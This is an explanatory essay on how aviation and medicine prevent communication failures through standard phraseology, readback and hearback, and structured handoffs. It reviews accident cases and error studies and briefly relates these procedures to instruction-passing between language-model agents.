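# Readback, standard phraseology and structured handoffs: what AI agents can take from aviation and medicine

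## Communication failures and the procedures written to prevent them

Aviation and medicine both depend on short messages. A controller tells a crew which altitude to fly, a doctor tells a nurse which dose to give, and a nurse going off shift tells the next one what still needs doing. People have died because someone misunderstood such a message, so both professions have written procedures that fix the wording of routine messages, require the receiver to repeat an instruction back, and set an order for handing over unfinished work. Software agents built on language models now also send each other instructions in ordinary language, and some of these procedures may be useful to them.

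In a hypothetical case, a doctor telephones a ward and asks the nurse to give a patient fifteen milligrams of a sedative. The nurse hears "fifty" and repeats "fifty milligrams." The doctor, already reading the next patient's chart, says yes, and the nurse gives the patient fifty milligrams.

The call went wrong at one particular point, and it could have gone wrong at others:

- The message is not received. The doctor means to call and forgets, or the line drops before the dose.
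- The message is received with wrong content. This is what happened here: the doctor said fifteen and the nurse heard fifty.
- The message is understood differently from what was meant. The nurse hears "fifteen milligrams" perfectly well and gives it every four hours, while the doctor meant fifteen for the whole night.
- The message is understood but not acted on. The nurse writes down the right dose, another patient collapses, and nobody gives the drug.

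A remedy for one of these failures may not fix another. Repeating the dose word for word would expose the mishearing, provided the doctor listened, but it would not clear up the confusion about the night.

*Air-ground Communication Safety Study* (Van Es, 2004), an analysis of incidents for Eurocontrol, the European air navigation safety organisation, describes a case in which a wrong readback went uncorrected. A crew had just landed in low visibility, and the tower told them to hold short of the parallel runway. The first officer instead read back a clearance to cross it, which crews usually got at that point. Another call on the tower loudspeaker drowned out the readback, so neither the controller nor the supervisor caught the error. The captain had missed the original instruction and took the readback as correct. An aircraft taking off on the parallel runway cleared the crossing aircraft's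 tail by less than 100 feet.

### Grounding

In *Grounding in Communication*, the psychologists Clark and Brennan (1991) start from the idea that saying something is not enough to communicate it. The two people also have to establish that the message was understood, a process they call grounding. A speaker presents an utterance, and the listener then has to give some evidence of having understood it. In one recorded conversation, a man asks a woman whether she and her husband have a car. She replies "have a car?", he says "yeah", and only then does she answer no. Clark and Brennan argue that he had not managed to ask her the question until she had checked it and he had confirmed it.

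People aim to understand each other only "to a criterion sufficient for current purposes". Someone listening to gossip can just nod now and then, but someone taking down a telephone number has to get every digit right. Callers to British directory enquiries repeated the number back more than 70% of the time. The readback rules of aviation and medicine therefore require what people already do, most of the time, when exact content matters.

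Clark and Brennan also distinguish four states a listener can be in: not noticing that anyone spoke, noticing but not hearing correctly, hearing correctly but not understanding, and understanding. The first three correspond to the first three failures in the list above. Grounding does not cover an instruction that is understood but not carried out, as when someone understands a request for a drug but leaves it in the cupboard.

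In conversation, people wait for positive evidence that they have been heard or understood, and do not assume that silence means success. Repeating a number shows that the listener heard it. A sensible answer to a question is evidence that the listener also understood it, because someone who had misunderstood would probably have answered oddly.

People also try to keep the joint effort of communicating low, and that effort depends on the medium. Speech fades at once, but a listener can interrupt as soon as something sounds wrong. An email's writer can revise it before sending, and its reader can reread it. But the writer cannot see the reader's confusion partway through a sentence, and the reader has to work out which earlier message the email answers.

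### Three families of procedure

Standard phraseology prescribes the words and word order of routine radio messages and gives each phrase one agreed meaning. It addresses wrong content and misunderstanding by removing, in advance, wordings that a listener could mishear or take two ways. Accidents such as the 1977 runway collision of two Boeing 747s at Tenerife led to some of its rules. Cushing (1995) cites a NASA study of 6,527 reports from pilots and controllers that classed 529 incidents as ambiguous phraseology, about one for every twelve reports. Fixed wording doesn't help when nobody sends the message, or when the receiver understands it and then forgets it.

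In a readback, the receiver repeats the message and the sender compares the repetition with the intended message, a check known as hearback. A missing readback means the message may not have arrived, and a wrong one means the receiver has the wrong content. A verbatim readback doesn't catch misunderstanding, because a receiver can repeat the right words and still have the wrong idea. A restatement, in which the receiver says in their own words what will happen next, gives the sender a chance to notice the misunderstanding.

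Catching a wrong readback then depends on the hearback, and the sender's expectations can bias that check. *Information Transfer Problems in the Aviation System* (Billings and Cheaney, 1981), a collection of NASA studies, traces many misunderstandings to expectation: the pilot hears the usual clearance, and the controller, expecting a correct readback, hears the clearance "read back as he gave it". One instructor pilot descended towards 10,000 feet when the controller had cleared the aircraft to 12,000. The pilot said that 99% of clearances in that area were to 10,000. Researchers have used recordings to measure how often readbacks go wrong on the radio and how often controllers catch the errors.

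The remaining family, the structured handoff, is used when responsibility for unfinished work passes from one person to another. The main danger then is that nobody mentions a relevant fact. A set list of topics makes omissions visible because each topic has its own place. A list that includes outstanding actions, as the hospital format I-PASS does, also helps somewhat to prevent instructions from being understood but never carried out, though it cannot ensure that anyone does the work.

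In a chapter of the NASA collection, Ralph Grayson examined 52 reported problems with the briefing that one air traffic controller gives the next on leaving a position. In five cases there was no briefing, in 21 it was incomplete, and in 26 it contained an error. The most common factor, cited 14 times, was that someone did not recall a relevant fact. In about half of the incomplete or inaccurate briefings that resulted from forgotten information, the information was available at the controller's position. The rules already required an oral briefing and specified its contents, but one supervisor pulled out a controller's headset plug, took over and said that he needed no briefing. Because Grayson's cases are all problems that people chose to report, they cannot give the failure rate of such briefings, but they do show that controllers don't always follow a required list.

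### AI agents and the harness

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools over many steps. It might search for a document, edit a file, run a program and then send a message to another agent, with the result of each step feeding into the next. The model itself only takes in and produces text. The harness, which is the ordinary software around the agent, runs the actions requested in that text, adds the results to the model's input, delivers messages and can enforce rules on both actions and messages. When one agent sends another an instruction, the harness copies the first agent's text into the second agent's input, alongside the second agent's own instructions and other working material. The second model produces its next text from this combined input. Anything in the first agent's input that it did not pass on is missing from the second agent's input unless the harness supplies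 it.

*Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (Yao, Zou and Hawkins, 2026) uses a small game to study grounding between agents. Two agents share a limited stock of resources such as wood and stone, and each has private projects that need a particular mix. In every round, each agent can send up to five messages in plain language. Each then submits its purchases as JSON, a text format with named fields that a program can read. The game software adds up the two orders, and neither agent gets a reward if the total exceeds the supply of any resource. The agents therefore use both free text, which only the other agent interprets, and a structured form that ordinary code can check.

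Of the four failures, wrong content changes most in this setting. Software that copies text exactly does not turn fifteen into fifty in transit, although the sending agent may have written fifty by mistake. Information can still go missing if the harness drops or shortens a message, or if the sender leaves something out. Agents can also misunderstand a message or fail to act on it without a noisy radio, and the pairs that Yao and colleagues tested lost track of commitments from one turn to the next.

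### Two much-quoted statistics

People often cite two claims to show the scale of human communication failure. One is that 70 to 80% of aviation incidents involve miscommunication, and the other is that communication failure is the leading root cause of serious harm in hospitals. Both are based on real data, but people use them to support stronger conclusions than the data justify.

The aviation figure comes from Billings and Cheaney. In 1976 NASA began to collect voluntary reports from pilots, controllers and others, and over five years it received more than 28,000. Over 70% of them involved a problem in transferring information, which supports the lower end of the popular range but is not the source of the 80%. The detailed count covers 12,373 consecutive reports from May 1978 to July 1980, of which about 73% contained at least one such problem. Experienced aviation staff read each report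 and judged whether a faulty or missing message had contributed to the unsafe situation. Billings and his co-author William Reynard acknowledge that the numbers depend heavily on that judgement.

What they counted is also wider than "miscommunication" suggests:

| Problem | Share of the 10,815 problems |
|---|---|
| Message never sent | 37% |
| Message inaccurate, incomplete, ambiguous or garbled | 37% |
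| Message correct but at the wrong time | 13% |
| Message not received, or misunderstood | 11% |
| Equipment failure | 3% |

About 15% of the problems for which the analysts recorded a medium concerned visual information, such as instruments, charts and radar displays. A pilot mishearing a controller, which is how most people picture miscommunication, belongs to the 11%. Readback can only work on a message that someone has sent, and failure to send one was as common as all the defects of wording and content combined.

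Billings and Cheaney's finding describes incident reports, most of them about events that harmed nobody. It is not an accident rate, which would divide accidents by flights or flying hours. People submitted the reports voluntarily and, as van Es points out, had a reason to report some events over others, because reporting brought limited immunity from enforcement action. The Flight Safety Foundation correctly restates the finding as a share of incident reports. But O'Daniel and Rosenstein, in *Professional Communication and Team Collaboration*, a chapter in a handbook for nurses, write that 70 percent of commercial flight accidents stemmed from communication failures among crew members. If that is the NASA figure, as it appears to be, they have mistaken reports for accidents and attributed a problem found across the whole aviation system to flight crews.

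Van Es searched airline, confidential and mandatory reporting systems for Europe-related problems in radio communication between controllers and pilots of larger commercial aircraft from January 2002 to August 2003. He found 444, which made up 1% of all reported occurrences and 23% of those related to air traffic control, or about 1.4 for every 10,000 flights. A rough check of accidents from 1980 to 2002 gave a similarly low share. These figures are very different from the 1981 finding but do not refute it, because Van Es counted a narrower class of problem against a broader set of occurrences, and his sources also depend on reporting. Neither study supports the claim that communication problems cause most aviation accidents.

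The hospital claim comes from the Joint Commission, an American body that accredits healthcare organisations. It collects reports of sentinel events, which are patient safety events that end in death, permanent harm or severe temporary harm. O'Daniel and Rosenstein give communication failure as the leading root cause of the events reported from 1995 to 2004. For 2022, the Joint Commission (2023) named failures in communication, teamwork and consistently following policies as the leading causes of 1,441 events. Becker's Hospital Review's *10 most common sentinel events in 2023* quotes much the same sentence for the following year. These later statements are weaker than the popular claim, since communication shares first place with two other causes. In the 2014 data, as listed by Becker's ASC Review in *The Joint Commission*, human factors and leadership both ranked above communication.

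Hospitals investigate their own events, usually by root cause analysis, and a Joint Commission specialist then reviews the results with them (Joint Commission, 2023). Investigators can name several causes for one event. Becker's ASC Review's *Top 10 causes of anesthesia-related sentinel events* covers 104 events, in which investigators named anaesthesia care in 62%, assessment in 56%, human factors in 55% and communication in 53%. A "leading" root cause is therefore the one that investigators recorded most often, and better communication would not necessarily have prevented the events in which they named it.

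The reported events are also a partial and self-selected sample. Hospitals volunteered 96% of the reports for 2023, and the Joint Commission's announcement of that year's data, *Now available*, warns that "epidemiological inferences are not reliable". An earlier Joint Commission notice, *Sentinel Event Data* (2015), states that only a small proportion of actual events are reported. Of the 1,575 reports that the Joint Commission received for 2024, 49% concerned patient falls. Information omitted at a change of shift can lead to a fall, but a hospital cannot determine from a count of falls and their attributed causes how many a readback rule or a handoff checklist would prevent. Measuring that requires introducing the procedure and comparing outcomes with and without it.

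## Standard phraseology in air traffic control

Air traffic control got some of its wording from the early decades of aviation radio, when noise was the main problem, and some from accidents in which investigators decided that a phrase had been dangerous, rather than from comparisons of that kind. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency that sets standards for civil aviation, publishes an international version. National regulators publish their own versions, which differ from it in places.

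Investigators found that all of the accidents below had causes besides an ambiguous word, and some of the rules that people trace to these accidents already existed. Popular accounts tend to leave this out and describe only the word, the crash and a new rule.

### "Cleared" for an approach

In December 1974 Trans World Airlines Flight 514, a Boeing 727 bound for Washington National Airport, diverted to Dulles because of high crosswinds. The crew planned to approach runway 12 using a radio beacon that gave direction and distance but no guidance on height. They were level at 7,000 feet, about 44 miles from the airport, when the controller told them, "you're cleared for a VOR/DME approach to runway 12." According to *Boeing 727-231*, the US Federal Aviation Administration's account of the accident, the captain remarked "Eighteen hundred is the bottom" and the first officer said "Start down."

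The chart gave 1,800 feet as a minimum altitude, but only for a later part of the approach. On the way down, the captain noticed a minimum of 3,400 feet on a published route to Round Hill, a waypoint they had not yet reached. He discussed it with the crew and decided it did not apply, because they were not on that route and the controller had cleared them for the approach. The aircraft hit Mount Weather in Virginia at an elevation of about 1,670 feet, and all 92 people on board died.

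The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Aircraft Accident Report* (1975) describes the two readings of the clearance. The captain believed that a controller watching him on radar would clear him for the approach without an altitude restriction only if he could safely descend all the way. The controller expected the crew to follow the altitudes on the chart and keep clear of the hills themselves.

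The FAA's manual for controllers already contained a rule that would have prevented this. Where terrain ruled out an unrestricted descent, controllers had to withhold the approach clearance or attach an altitude restriction to it. But FAA witnesses testified that the rule covered only a "radar arrival", and that Flight 514 was not one because no controller had directed it onto the final approach course. Nobody had defined "radar arrival" or "final approach course". The Board accepted that the manual allowed the FAA's interpretation, but thought the controller should have treated the flight as a radar arrival anyway.

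The FAA had known about the ambiguity for years. The US Air Force questioned the procedure in 1967, and in 1970 TWA wrote to the FAA that the situation was potentially disastrous. That December the FAA cautioned its controllers in an internal notice, which it cancelled less than six months later. Earlier in 1970 it had deleted an instruction in the pilots' manual to start descending to the approach altitude as soon as possible after an approach clearance. It did not mark the change, and some pilots never noticed it. About six weeks before the crash, another airline's crew descended to 1,800 feet too early on the same approach and landed safely. They reported the mistake to their company, which warned its pilots but saw no need to recommend anything to the FAA.

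The Board named the crew's decision to descend as the probable cause, and attributed that decision to unclear control procedures. It also faulted the chart, whose side view left out Round Hill, and the captain, who had doubts but did not ask. About half an hour earlier, another crew had questioned a similar clearance. The controller told them the minimum altitude and offered a radar-guided approach, which they took.

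After the accident the FAA changed its procedures to have controllers issue altitude restrictions with this type of approach. It also amended its regulations to require pilots to ask at once if they were unsure of a clearance. The National Transportation Safety Board's *Safety Recommendation* (1975) called for a single lexicon of control terms for pilots and controllers, with definitions as close as possible to ICAO's. The pilots' manual already had a glossary before the accident, but it did not define the disputed terms, and controllers worked from a different book. *Landmark Accidents Cleared for the Approach*, an article from AOPA, the American private pilots' association, nevertheless credits the accident with adding the glossary.

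### "Take-off", "two" and "priority"

The Tenerife collision of March 1977 killed 583 people, more than any other aviation accident. A KLM 747 stood at one end of a fog-covered runway while a Pan American 747 taxied towards it. The controller gave the KLM crew a route clearance, which tells a crew where to fly once airborne but does not permit them to take off. However, his message included the words "right turn after take-off". The first officer read it back and added a phrase usually transcribed as "we are now at take-off", while the captain was already starting to accelerate.

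The controller thought the aircraft was in position and waiting. He replied "OK" and, after a pause, told the crew to stand by for take-off. At the same moment, the Pan American crew radioed that they were still on the runway. The two signals interfered, and the KLM crew heard little after the "OK" except a squeal. Cushing explains the first officer's odd phrase as a carry-over from Dutch, which can express an action in progress with a word equivalent to "at".

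The Spanish investigators concluded that the fundamental cause was the captain's decision to take off without clearance. He was close to his legal limit on duty hours, and when his flight engineer asked whether the other aircraft was clear of the runway, he said yes. Dutch investigators put more weight on the mutual misunderstanding. Crews already needed a take-off clearance before the accident, but the restriction on the word "take-off" came afterwards. The Spanish report recommended keeping the word out of route clearances, and ICAO now reserves it for giving or cancelling a take-off clearance. Pilots and controllers otherwise say "departure" or "airborne".

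Flying Tiger 66, a cargo 747 approaching Kuala Lumpur in February 1989, crashed after its crew misunderstood an altitude clearance. The controller said "descend two four zero zero", meaning 2,400 feet. The crew evidently heard "two" as "to", because they replied "OK, four zero zero". Nobody corrected them, and the aircraft hit a hillside, killing all four people on board. The crew had a chart showing the 2,400-foot minimum, but they had not prepared the approach properly and did not respond to repeated ground proximity alarms.

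Some American controllers already used a safer form, "descend and maintain two thousand four hundred", and the accident reinforced that convention. In this form, "maintain" separates "descend" from the number, and "thousand" and "hundred" show the number's size. British guidance deals with the same hazard by putting "altitude" or "height" between "to" and the number.

In January 1990 Avianca 52, a Boeing 707 from Colombia, ran out of fuel near New York's Kennedy Airport and crashed on Long Island, killing 73 of the 158 people on board. Controllers had kept it in holding patterns for more than an hour. The first officer told them "I think we need priority" and, after a failed first landing attempt, that the aircraft was running out of fuel, but he never used the word "emergency". The crew seem to have thought they had made their situation clear, but the controllers heard a request for quicker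 handling, which did not oblige them to clear other traffic out of the way.

The US investigators blamed the crew for managing the fuel badly and not declaring an emergency. They also cited poor management of traffic into New York and the lack of standard terms for low fuel. The crew could have used "mayday", a general distress call that had existed for decades. In 2012 ICAO added two expressions specifically for fuel. Pilots say "minimum fuel" when the aircraft is committed to one airport and any further delay could cut into its final reserve. They say "mayday fuel" to declare an emergency when they expect to land with less than that reserve.

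### How the wording works

ICAO's rules are mainly in Annex 10 to the Chicago Convention, the air traffic management procedures (Doc 4444) and a radiotelephony manual (Doc 9432). Their basic principle is that a phrase should have one meaning everywhere. The United States used to break this principle in a dangerous way. American controllers said "position and hold" to send an aircraft onto the runway to wait there, while controllers elsewhere said "taxi to holding position" to make an aircraft stop before the runway. A pilot who had learned one system could easily misunderstand the other. In 2010 the FAA replaced "position and hold" with ICAO's "line up and wait".

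The Volpe Center's *An Analysis of Tower (Ground) Controller-Pilot Voice Communications*, a US transport department study of ground-control recordings, recommended that the FAA compile a list of such national differences for controllers and international crews.

Reserving the word "take-off" for one use protects against partly heard messages. Transmissions often overlap, and a pilot who catches only that word should be able to assume that the message concerns permission to take off. This works only if everyone on the frequency avoids using the word for anything else.

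Controllers and pilots say most numbers digit by digit, because words like "seventeen" and "seventy" sound alike on a poor radio. A heading of 170 degrees is "one seven zero". Altitudes in whole hundreds and thousands are an exception, as in "two thousand four hundred". In 1992 the FAA allowed controllers to repeat an altitude in grouped form for emphasis, saying "seventeen" as well as "one seven". The Volpe Center warned that this could confuse foreign pilots, whose languages may group numbers differently.

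Some digits also have a prescribed pronunciation. Nine becomes "niner", which is harder to confuse with five, and four becomes "fower". The spelling alphabet also makes letters harder to confuse, replacing the similar-sounding "B", "D" and "P" with "Bravo", "Delta" and "Papa". Its present version dates from 1956, before all of these accidents.

When words come in a fixed order, the listener knows what to expect next. Estival and Molesworth, in *Errors in air-ground pilot communication*, give the example of a controller who says "ABC. Climb to 2500. Maintain runway heading until advised." The call sign comes first, so the right pilot starts listening and the others know the instruction is not for them. The pilot repeats the instruction and puts the call sign at the end.

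Word order matters most when a clearance depends on a condition. When one aircraft must enter the runway after another has landed, the controller names the landing aircraft first, gives the instruction, and then briefly repeats the condition, as in "behind the landing 737, line up behind". A pilot who missed the opening words would still hear the final "behind".

Every instruction needs a call sign because every pilot on the frequency hears it. The Volpe Center advised controllers and pilots to use the full call sign, and asked pilots expecting an instruction to wait for the full call sign before acting. Shortening call signs saves about a second but makes it more likely that two flights with similar numbers will respond to the same message.

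Finally, ICAO gives a small set of replies fixed meanings:

| Reply | Meaning |
|---|---|
| ROGER | I have received all of your last transmission |
| WILCO | I understand your message and will comply with it |
| UNABLE | I cannot comply, normally followed by the reason |
| SAY AGAIN | Repeat all of your last transmission, or the part I name |
| AFFIRM / NEGATIVE | Yes / no, permission refused, or that is not correct |
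| STANDBY | Wait and I will call you |

ROGER and WILCO correspond to different levels of understanding that Clark and Brennan describe. ROGER means only that the message arrived. WILCO also means that the pilot has understood it and will act on it, though a pilot can be wrong about having understood. Everyday English does not clearly distinguish these meanings, and the "OK" at Tenerife could have meant almost any of them. UNABLE gives a pilot a short, routine way to refuse a controller, which matters when a junior first officer is speaking to a busy approach unit.

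### Plain language and English

Standard phrases cover routine traffic, but not events such as a passenger having a heart attack or smoke with an unfamiliar smell. When no phrase fits, pilots and controllers use plain language, which ICAO still expects to be clear, brief and as close to the standard phrases as possible. They are therefore most likely to lose the protection of fixed wording in unusual situations, when they are also under most pressure.

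Pilots and controllers on international routes must be able to speak ordinary English as well as use standard phrases. ICAO made English the international language of aviation in the late 1940s but for a long time did not test speakers' proficiency. In 2003 it adopted proficiency requirements for pilots and controllers, after Cushing and others drew attention to language-related accidents. ICAO rates speakers from 1 to 6 on pronunciation, grammatical structure, vocabulary, fluency, comprehension and interaction. The lowest of the six marks is the speaker's overall level, which must be at least 4.

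Problems have continued since. In 2011, according to Estival and Molesworth, a China Eastern Airbus with 245 people on board took off from Osaka without clearance, and the airline then said it would improve its pilots' English training. They also cite a study of Bangkok's airport in which pilots failed to understand 79 of 312 controller messages. Misunderstandings there were most common between Thai controllers and foreign pilots who were not native English speakers. But Estival and Molesworth insist that native speakers have to learn aviation English too. A native speaker can lapse without noticing into fast, idiomatic speech that a foreign listener may not be able to follow.

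### "Number one" at Haneda

A crew can misunderstand a controller who uses ordinary wording correctly. On 2 January 2024, a Japan Coast Guard turboprop was leaving Tokyo's Haneda Airport with earthquake relief supplies. The tower controller said "Number one, taxi to holding point C5", meaning that the aircraft was first in the departure order and should stop before the runway. The turboprop went onto the runway and stopped there. A landing Japan Airlines Airbus struck it just over a minute after it had passed the holding position. Five of the six people on the coast guard aircraft died, and all 379 on the Airbus got out.

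According to the Japan Transport Safety Board's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Interim Report* (2024), the captain remembered a different instruction: "Runway 34R, line up and wait, you are Number one". The controller had directed him to an entrance partway along the runway while other aircraft were heading for its end. He took this to mean that he had priority because of the relief supplies, but the controller had decided that a supply flight needed no priority. "Number one" described the aircraft's place in the queue and gave no permission to enter the runway, but it fit the captain's belief that he had priority.

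Asia Business Daily's *Mistaking 'Number One' for 'Takeoff Clearance'*, relaying the Japanese broadcaster NHK, reported that the captain had mistaken the phrase for a take-off clearance. However, the Japan Transport Safety Board was still analysing why the crew believed they could enter the runway when it published its second interim report, *Aircraft Accident Investigation* (2025), in December 2025. The first officer had read the instruction back correctly but then ran the checklist that crews use after receiving clearance to enter the runway. The Board is also examining the captain's fatigue and the fact that he had not flown that aircraft type in the previous 30 days. The coast guard's base had no rule against distracting conversation during take-off and landing.

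The collision had other causes besides the crew's mistake. The Japan News' *Aircraft Collision at Haneda Airport* (2026) reports that a warning appeared on the controller's screen when the turboprop entered the runway, but the tower staff did not notice it. The Japan Airlines pilots did not see the turboprop either. Shortly after the accident, the authorities told controllers to temporarily stop announcing departure order. They have since added a sound to the warning.

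That precaution seems sensible, since pilots can manage without the information, but it may not have removed the cause. "Line up and wait" is among the clearest phrases in the ICAO list, yet the captain remembered hearing it when the controller had not said it. Careful wording can remove a cue that encourages a false expectation, but it has less effect when someone fills in the missing words from memory.

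### What the measurements show

Controllers and pilots often depart from the prescribed wording. O. Veronika Prinzo of the FAA's Civil Aeromedical Institute analysed nine hours of recordings from three American approach control facilities. She divided the speech into small units, such as an instruction to change heading or a call sign, and compared each with the official wording. Koenig (1997), in *Excess Words, Partial Readbacks Score High in Analysis of Pilot-ATC Communication Errors*, reports that about 2,500 of the controllers' 6,300 units (40%) contained at least one error, as did 3,500 of the pilots' 5,900 units (59%). Koenig's opening summary gives the controllers' figure as 40% of 2,500, but the detailed results show that 2,500 is the number of units with errors.

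These rates include many errors that are unlikely to cause misunderstanding. If a controller said "say your speed" where the manual has "say airspeed", Prinzo recorded two errors, an extra word and a substitution. Of the controllers' errors in giving instructions at one facility, 47% were omissions and 22% were extra words. The omissions mostly involved radio frequencies, where controllers commonly left out "point". A pilot who hears "one one niner one" instead of "one one niner point one" will almost always dial the right frequency. Prinzo noted that extra words rarely change the meaning of a message, though they take up airtime that someone else may need.

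The pilots' figure needs even more caution, because the rules did not require pilots to use the controllers' phraseology. Prinzo applied the controllers' standard to them only when they tried to repeat an instruction word for word. Some of her findings were still worrying. One pilot replied, "One seventy, for six, twenty-one twenty". "One seventy" could be a speed or a heading, "for six" apparently means descending to 6,000 feet, and "twenty-one twenty" is an incomplete call sign.

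Controllers in Prinzo's sample produced more than four non-standard units a minute, but accidents are far less common. This is presumably in part because listeners usually know roughly what to expect and can fill in a missing word. The same habit of relying on expectation misled the Haneda captain. Prinzo's count shows that compliance was loose at three facilities in the 1990s, but it doesn't identify the few deviations that mattered. Her report suggested, without testing the idea, that operational errors and near-collisions "might" become less frequent if people followed the standard more closely.

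Experiments on radio communication have mostly varied factors other than whether the wording is standard. Estival and Molesworth, for example, had 17 pilots each fly eight short simulator flights, and varied the controller's speech rate (about 90 or 160 words a minute), the message length (fewer than three items, or four or more), the pilots' workload and the amount of radio traffic. Unlike Prinzo, they did not count extra words or a changed order as errors. In an earlier analysis, they found that pilots, particularly non-native speakers, made more errors when the controller spoke faster. They also cite an experiment by Barshi and Farris in which non-pilots made twice as many errors when messages had four or more items.

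The closest thing to a test of phraseology is Judith Bürki-Cohen's laboratory work at the Volpe Center on how the format and complexity of a clearance affect what pilots remember. Her work covers particular features of the wording. None of these studies compares how many misunderstandings occur with the whole system of fixed phrases and with ordinary careful English. Regulators could hardly run such a trial on live traffic, but a simulator version looks feasible.

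Accident records can't isolate the effect of better wording, because the wording always changed alongside other safety measures. After TWA 514, the FAA revised the rules for approach clearances, but it also required ground proximity alarms in airliners and gave controllers an automatic warning when an aircraft strayed from its altitude. Approach charts became clearer too. The FAA credits the alarms and their successors with helping to cut crashes into terrain from one in every three million flights to fewer than one in 20 million. Better wording may account for some of that improvement.

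## Readback and hearback on the radio

A pilot can mishear even a perfectly worded instruction, and the readback gives the controller a chance to catch the error. The pilot repeats the instruction and adds the aircraft's call sign. The controller listens for any difference, which is the hearback, and corrects the pilot if there is one. The pilot then reads back the correction.

*An Analysis of En Route Controller-Pilot Voice Communications* (Cardosi, 1993) quotes an exchange in which readback and hearback worked as intended. A controller told an airline crew to fly a heading of 180 degrees, join an airway, resume their own navigation and descend to 12,000 feet. The controller stumbled over the heading, saying "1, correction" before giving it in full. The pilot read back a heading of 120 and asked whether the altitude was 16,000 or 12,000 feet. The controller repeated the heading, the airway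 and the altitude, and the pilot read all three back correctly, so the exchange took four transmissions instead of two.

The check failed on another of Cardosi's tapes. The controller cleared an aircraft to descend to 12,000 feet ("one two thousand"), and the pilot replied that he was leaving 20,000 feet for "two thousand". In the next transmission, the controller gave the local altimeter setting (the air pressure pilots dial in so their altimeters read correctly) but did not mention the 10,000-foot error. In a third case, the controller gave an altitude, an altimeter setting and a speed of 200 knots. The pilot read back 300 knots and a wrong altimeter setting. The controller corrected the altimeter setting, which was the last thing the pilot had said, but missed the speed.

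### What pilots have to read back

ICAO's air traffic management procedures require crews to read back the safety-related parts of any clearance they receive by voice. They must always repeat:

- route clearances
- any clearance or instruction to enter, land on, take off from, cross, hold short of, taxi on or backtrack along a runway
- the runway in use, altimeter settings, and the transponder code that identifies the aircraft on radar
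- instructions about altitude, heading and speed
- the transition level, at which descending crews change from a standard pressure setting to the local one

For other instructions, including those that depend on a condition, the pilot can read the message back or reply in a way that makes clear they have understood and will comply. The controller must listen to the readback and correct any discrepancy at once.

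Most items on the list are numbers or runway names. A listener who mishears one usually ends up with another plausible value, and nothing else in the message shows that it is wrong.

ROGER is no substitute for a readback, because it confirms only that the pilot received a transmission. *Pilot-Controller Communication Errors* (Cardosi, Falzarano and Han, 1998) examines reports that pilots and controllers sent to NASA's voluntary reporting system. One described a copilot who did not believe in full readbacks because they cluttered the frequency. He answered "Roger" to an instruction to enter the runway and wait. The controller had meant it for another aircraft, and an incoming flight had to abandon its landing. In another report, a crew asked to fly directly to a navigation point. The controller said "unable", the captain heard "when able", and the first officer replied with only the flight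 number, so nobody noticed the mistake.

Repeating only the number is not much better. One controller told two aircraft, one after the other, to turn to a heading of 270. The first pilot said "Roger 270", and the second said "OK, leaving 310 for 270". The controller assumed that the second pilot was changing heading, but he was descending from 31,000 to 27,000 feet, and his aircraft came closer to another than the rules allow. Cardosi and colleagues therefore advise pilots to say what the number refers to, as in "climbing to 230".

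American pilots in the early 1990s often did less than ICAO's list requires. Cardosi says that they were encouraged to give readbacks, and that a bare acknowledgement was often necessary on crowded frequencies. Between airports, pilots gave a full readback to 71% of clearances and a partial one to 12%. *An Analysis of Tower (Local) Controller-Pilot Voice Communications* (Cardosi, 1994) reports 28% full and 37% partial readbacks at airport towers. Pilots there answered another 27% of messages with only an acknowledgement, and 7% with just a click of the microphone switch.

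### How often readbacks go wrong

Cardosi's first study used tapes from eight en route centres, which control aircraft between airports. The analysis covers 47 hours of tape, not the 48 given in the abstract, because one tape was faulty. About half came from busy periods and half from moderately busy ones. A former controller and three pilots listened to 3,576 clearances and found 27 readback errors, a rate of 0.8%. Controllers failed to correct three of them, or 11%.

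Her tower study used the same method at ten airports. It covered 8,444 messages in 48 hours of recordings, or 49 according to the abstract. Pilots made 19 readback errors (0.2%), and controllers left seven uncorrected (37%). Seven of the 19 concerned taxi instructions, and in five the pilot confused left and right runways with the same number.

Counting such errors takes some judgement. A controller told one pilot to cross runway 29 left, and the pilot read back 29 right. Because he had just landed on 29 right, the analysts judged this a slip of the tongue and left it out of both counts.

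In 1996 Cardosi, Brett and Han analysed 48 hours of recordings for the FAA from eight approach control facilities, which handle aircraft climbing away from airports and descending towards them. Cardosi and colleagues later reported that readback errors on recordings like these occurred in fewer than 1% of controllers' transmissions, and that approach controllers corrected 60% of the errors. These figures are probably the source of the often-quoted claim that about 1% of readbacks are wrong and controllers miss 40% of those.

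Controllers corrected 89% of readback errors en route, 63% at towers, 60% in approach control and 50% on the ground-control frequencies that direct taxiing aircraft. These percentages are based on very few errors. If the en route controllers had missed one more, their correction rate would have fallen from 89% to 85%.

A later study, *The Outcome of ATC Message Complexity on Pilot Readback Performance* (Prinzo, Hendrix and Hendrix, 2006), seems to contradict all of this. It analysed just over 50 hours of recordings from the five busiest American approach control facilities, made between October 2003 and February 2004. It compared 11,159 controller messages with the pilots' replies and found 723 errors in 688 of the replies (6.2%). Controllers left 665 of the errors (92%) uncorrected.

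Most of the difference comes from what the researchers counted as an error. Cardosi counted an error only when the pilot said something different from the instruction, such as another number, direction or place. If the pilot left an item out, she classed the reply as a partial readback. Prinzo and colleagues counted many omissions as errors, and these made up 64% of their total. For example, they counted an error when a pilot said "eighty knots" for 180 knots, or repeated a speed without naming the point up to which it applied. They state that a correct readback in non-standard words is not an error. However, their scoring guide lists "twelve" as a faulty reply to an instruction to climb to 12,000 feet, because it leaves out the words that mark the number as an altitude.

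Controllers corrected only eight of the 461 omissions. That isn't very surprising, because a controller who has just assigned 180 knots will know what "eighty knots" means. When Prinzo and colleagues applied a looser standard that excused many of these shortened replies, the error rate fell from 6.2% to 1.3%.

The difference in how often controllers corrected errors is harder to explain away. In 128 cases the pilot substituted a wrong number, which Cardosi would also have counted as an error. Controllers corrected 38 of these, or 30%, about half the share in the earlier approach control study. They corrected only four of the 13 wrong altitudes.

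One possible reason is that Prinzo and colleagues asked only for recordings of peak traffic, while the earlier researchers also included moderately busy periods. Prinzo and colleagues also had far more errors in their sample, so their percentage is less likely to be due to chance. But a controller who didn't correct an error may still have noticed it and watched the radar display to see what the aircraft did. Prinzo and colleagues couldn't check this because they had only the sound recordings.

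The table shows what each set of figures implies for 1,000 messages.

| Basis | Wrong readbacks | Left uncorrected |
|---|---|---|
| Cardosi, en route centres | 8 | 1 |
| Cardosi, towers | 2 | 1 |
| Often-quoted rates (1% wrong, 40% uncorrected) | 10 | 4 |
| Prinzo and colleagues, all errors (6% wrong, 92% uncorrected) | 60 | about 55 |
| Prinzo and colleagues, wrong numbers only | 11 | 8 |

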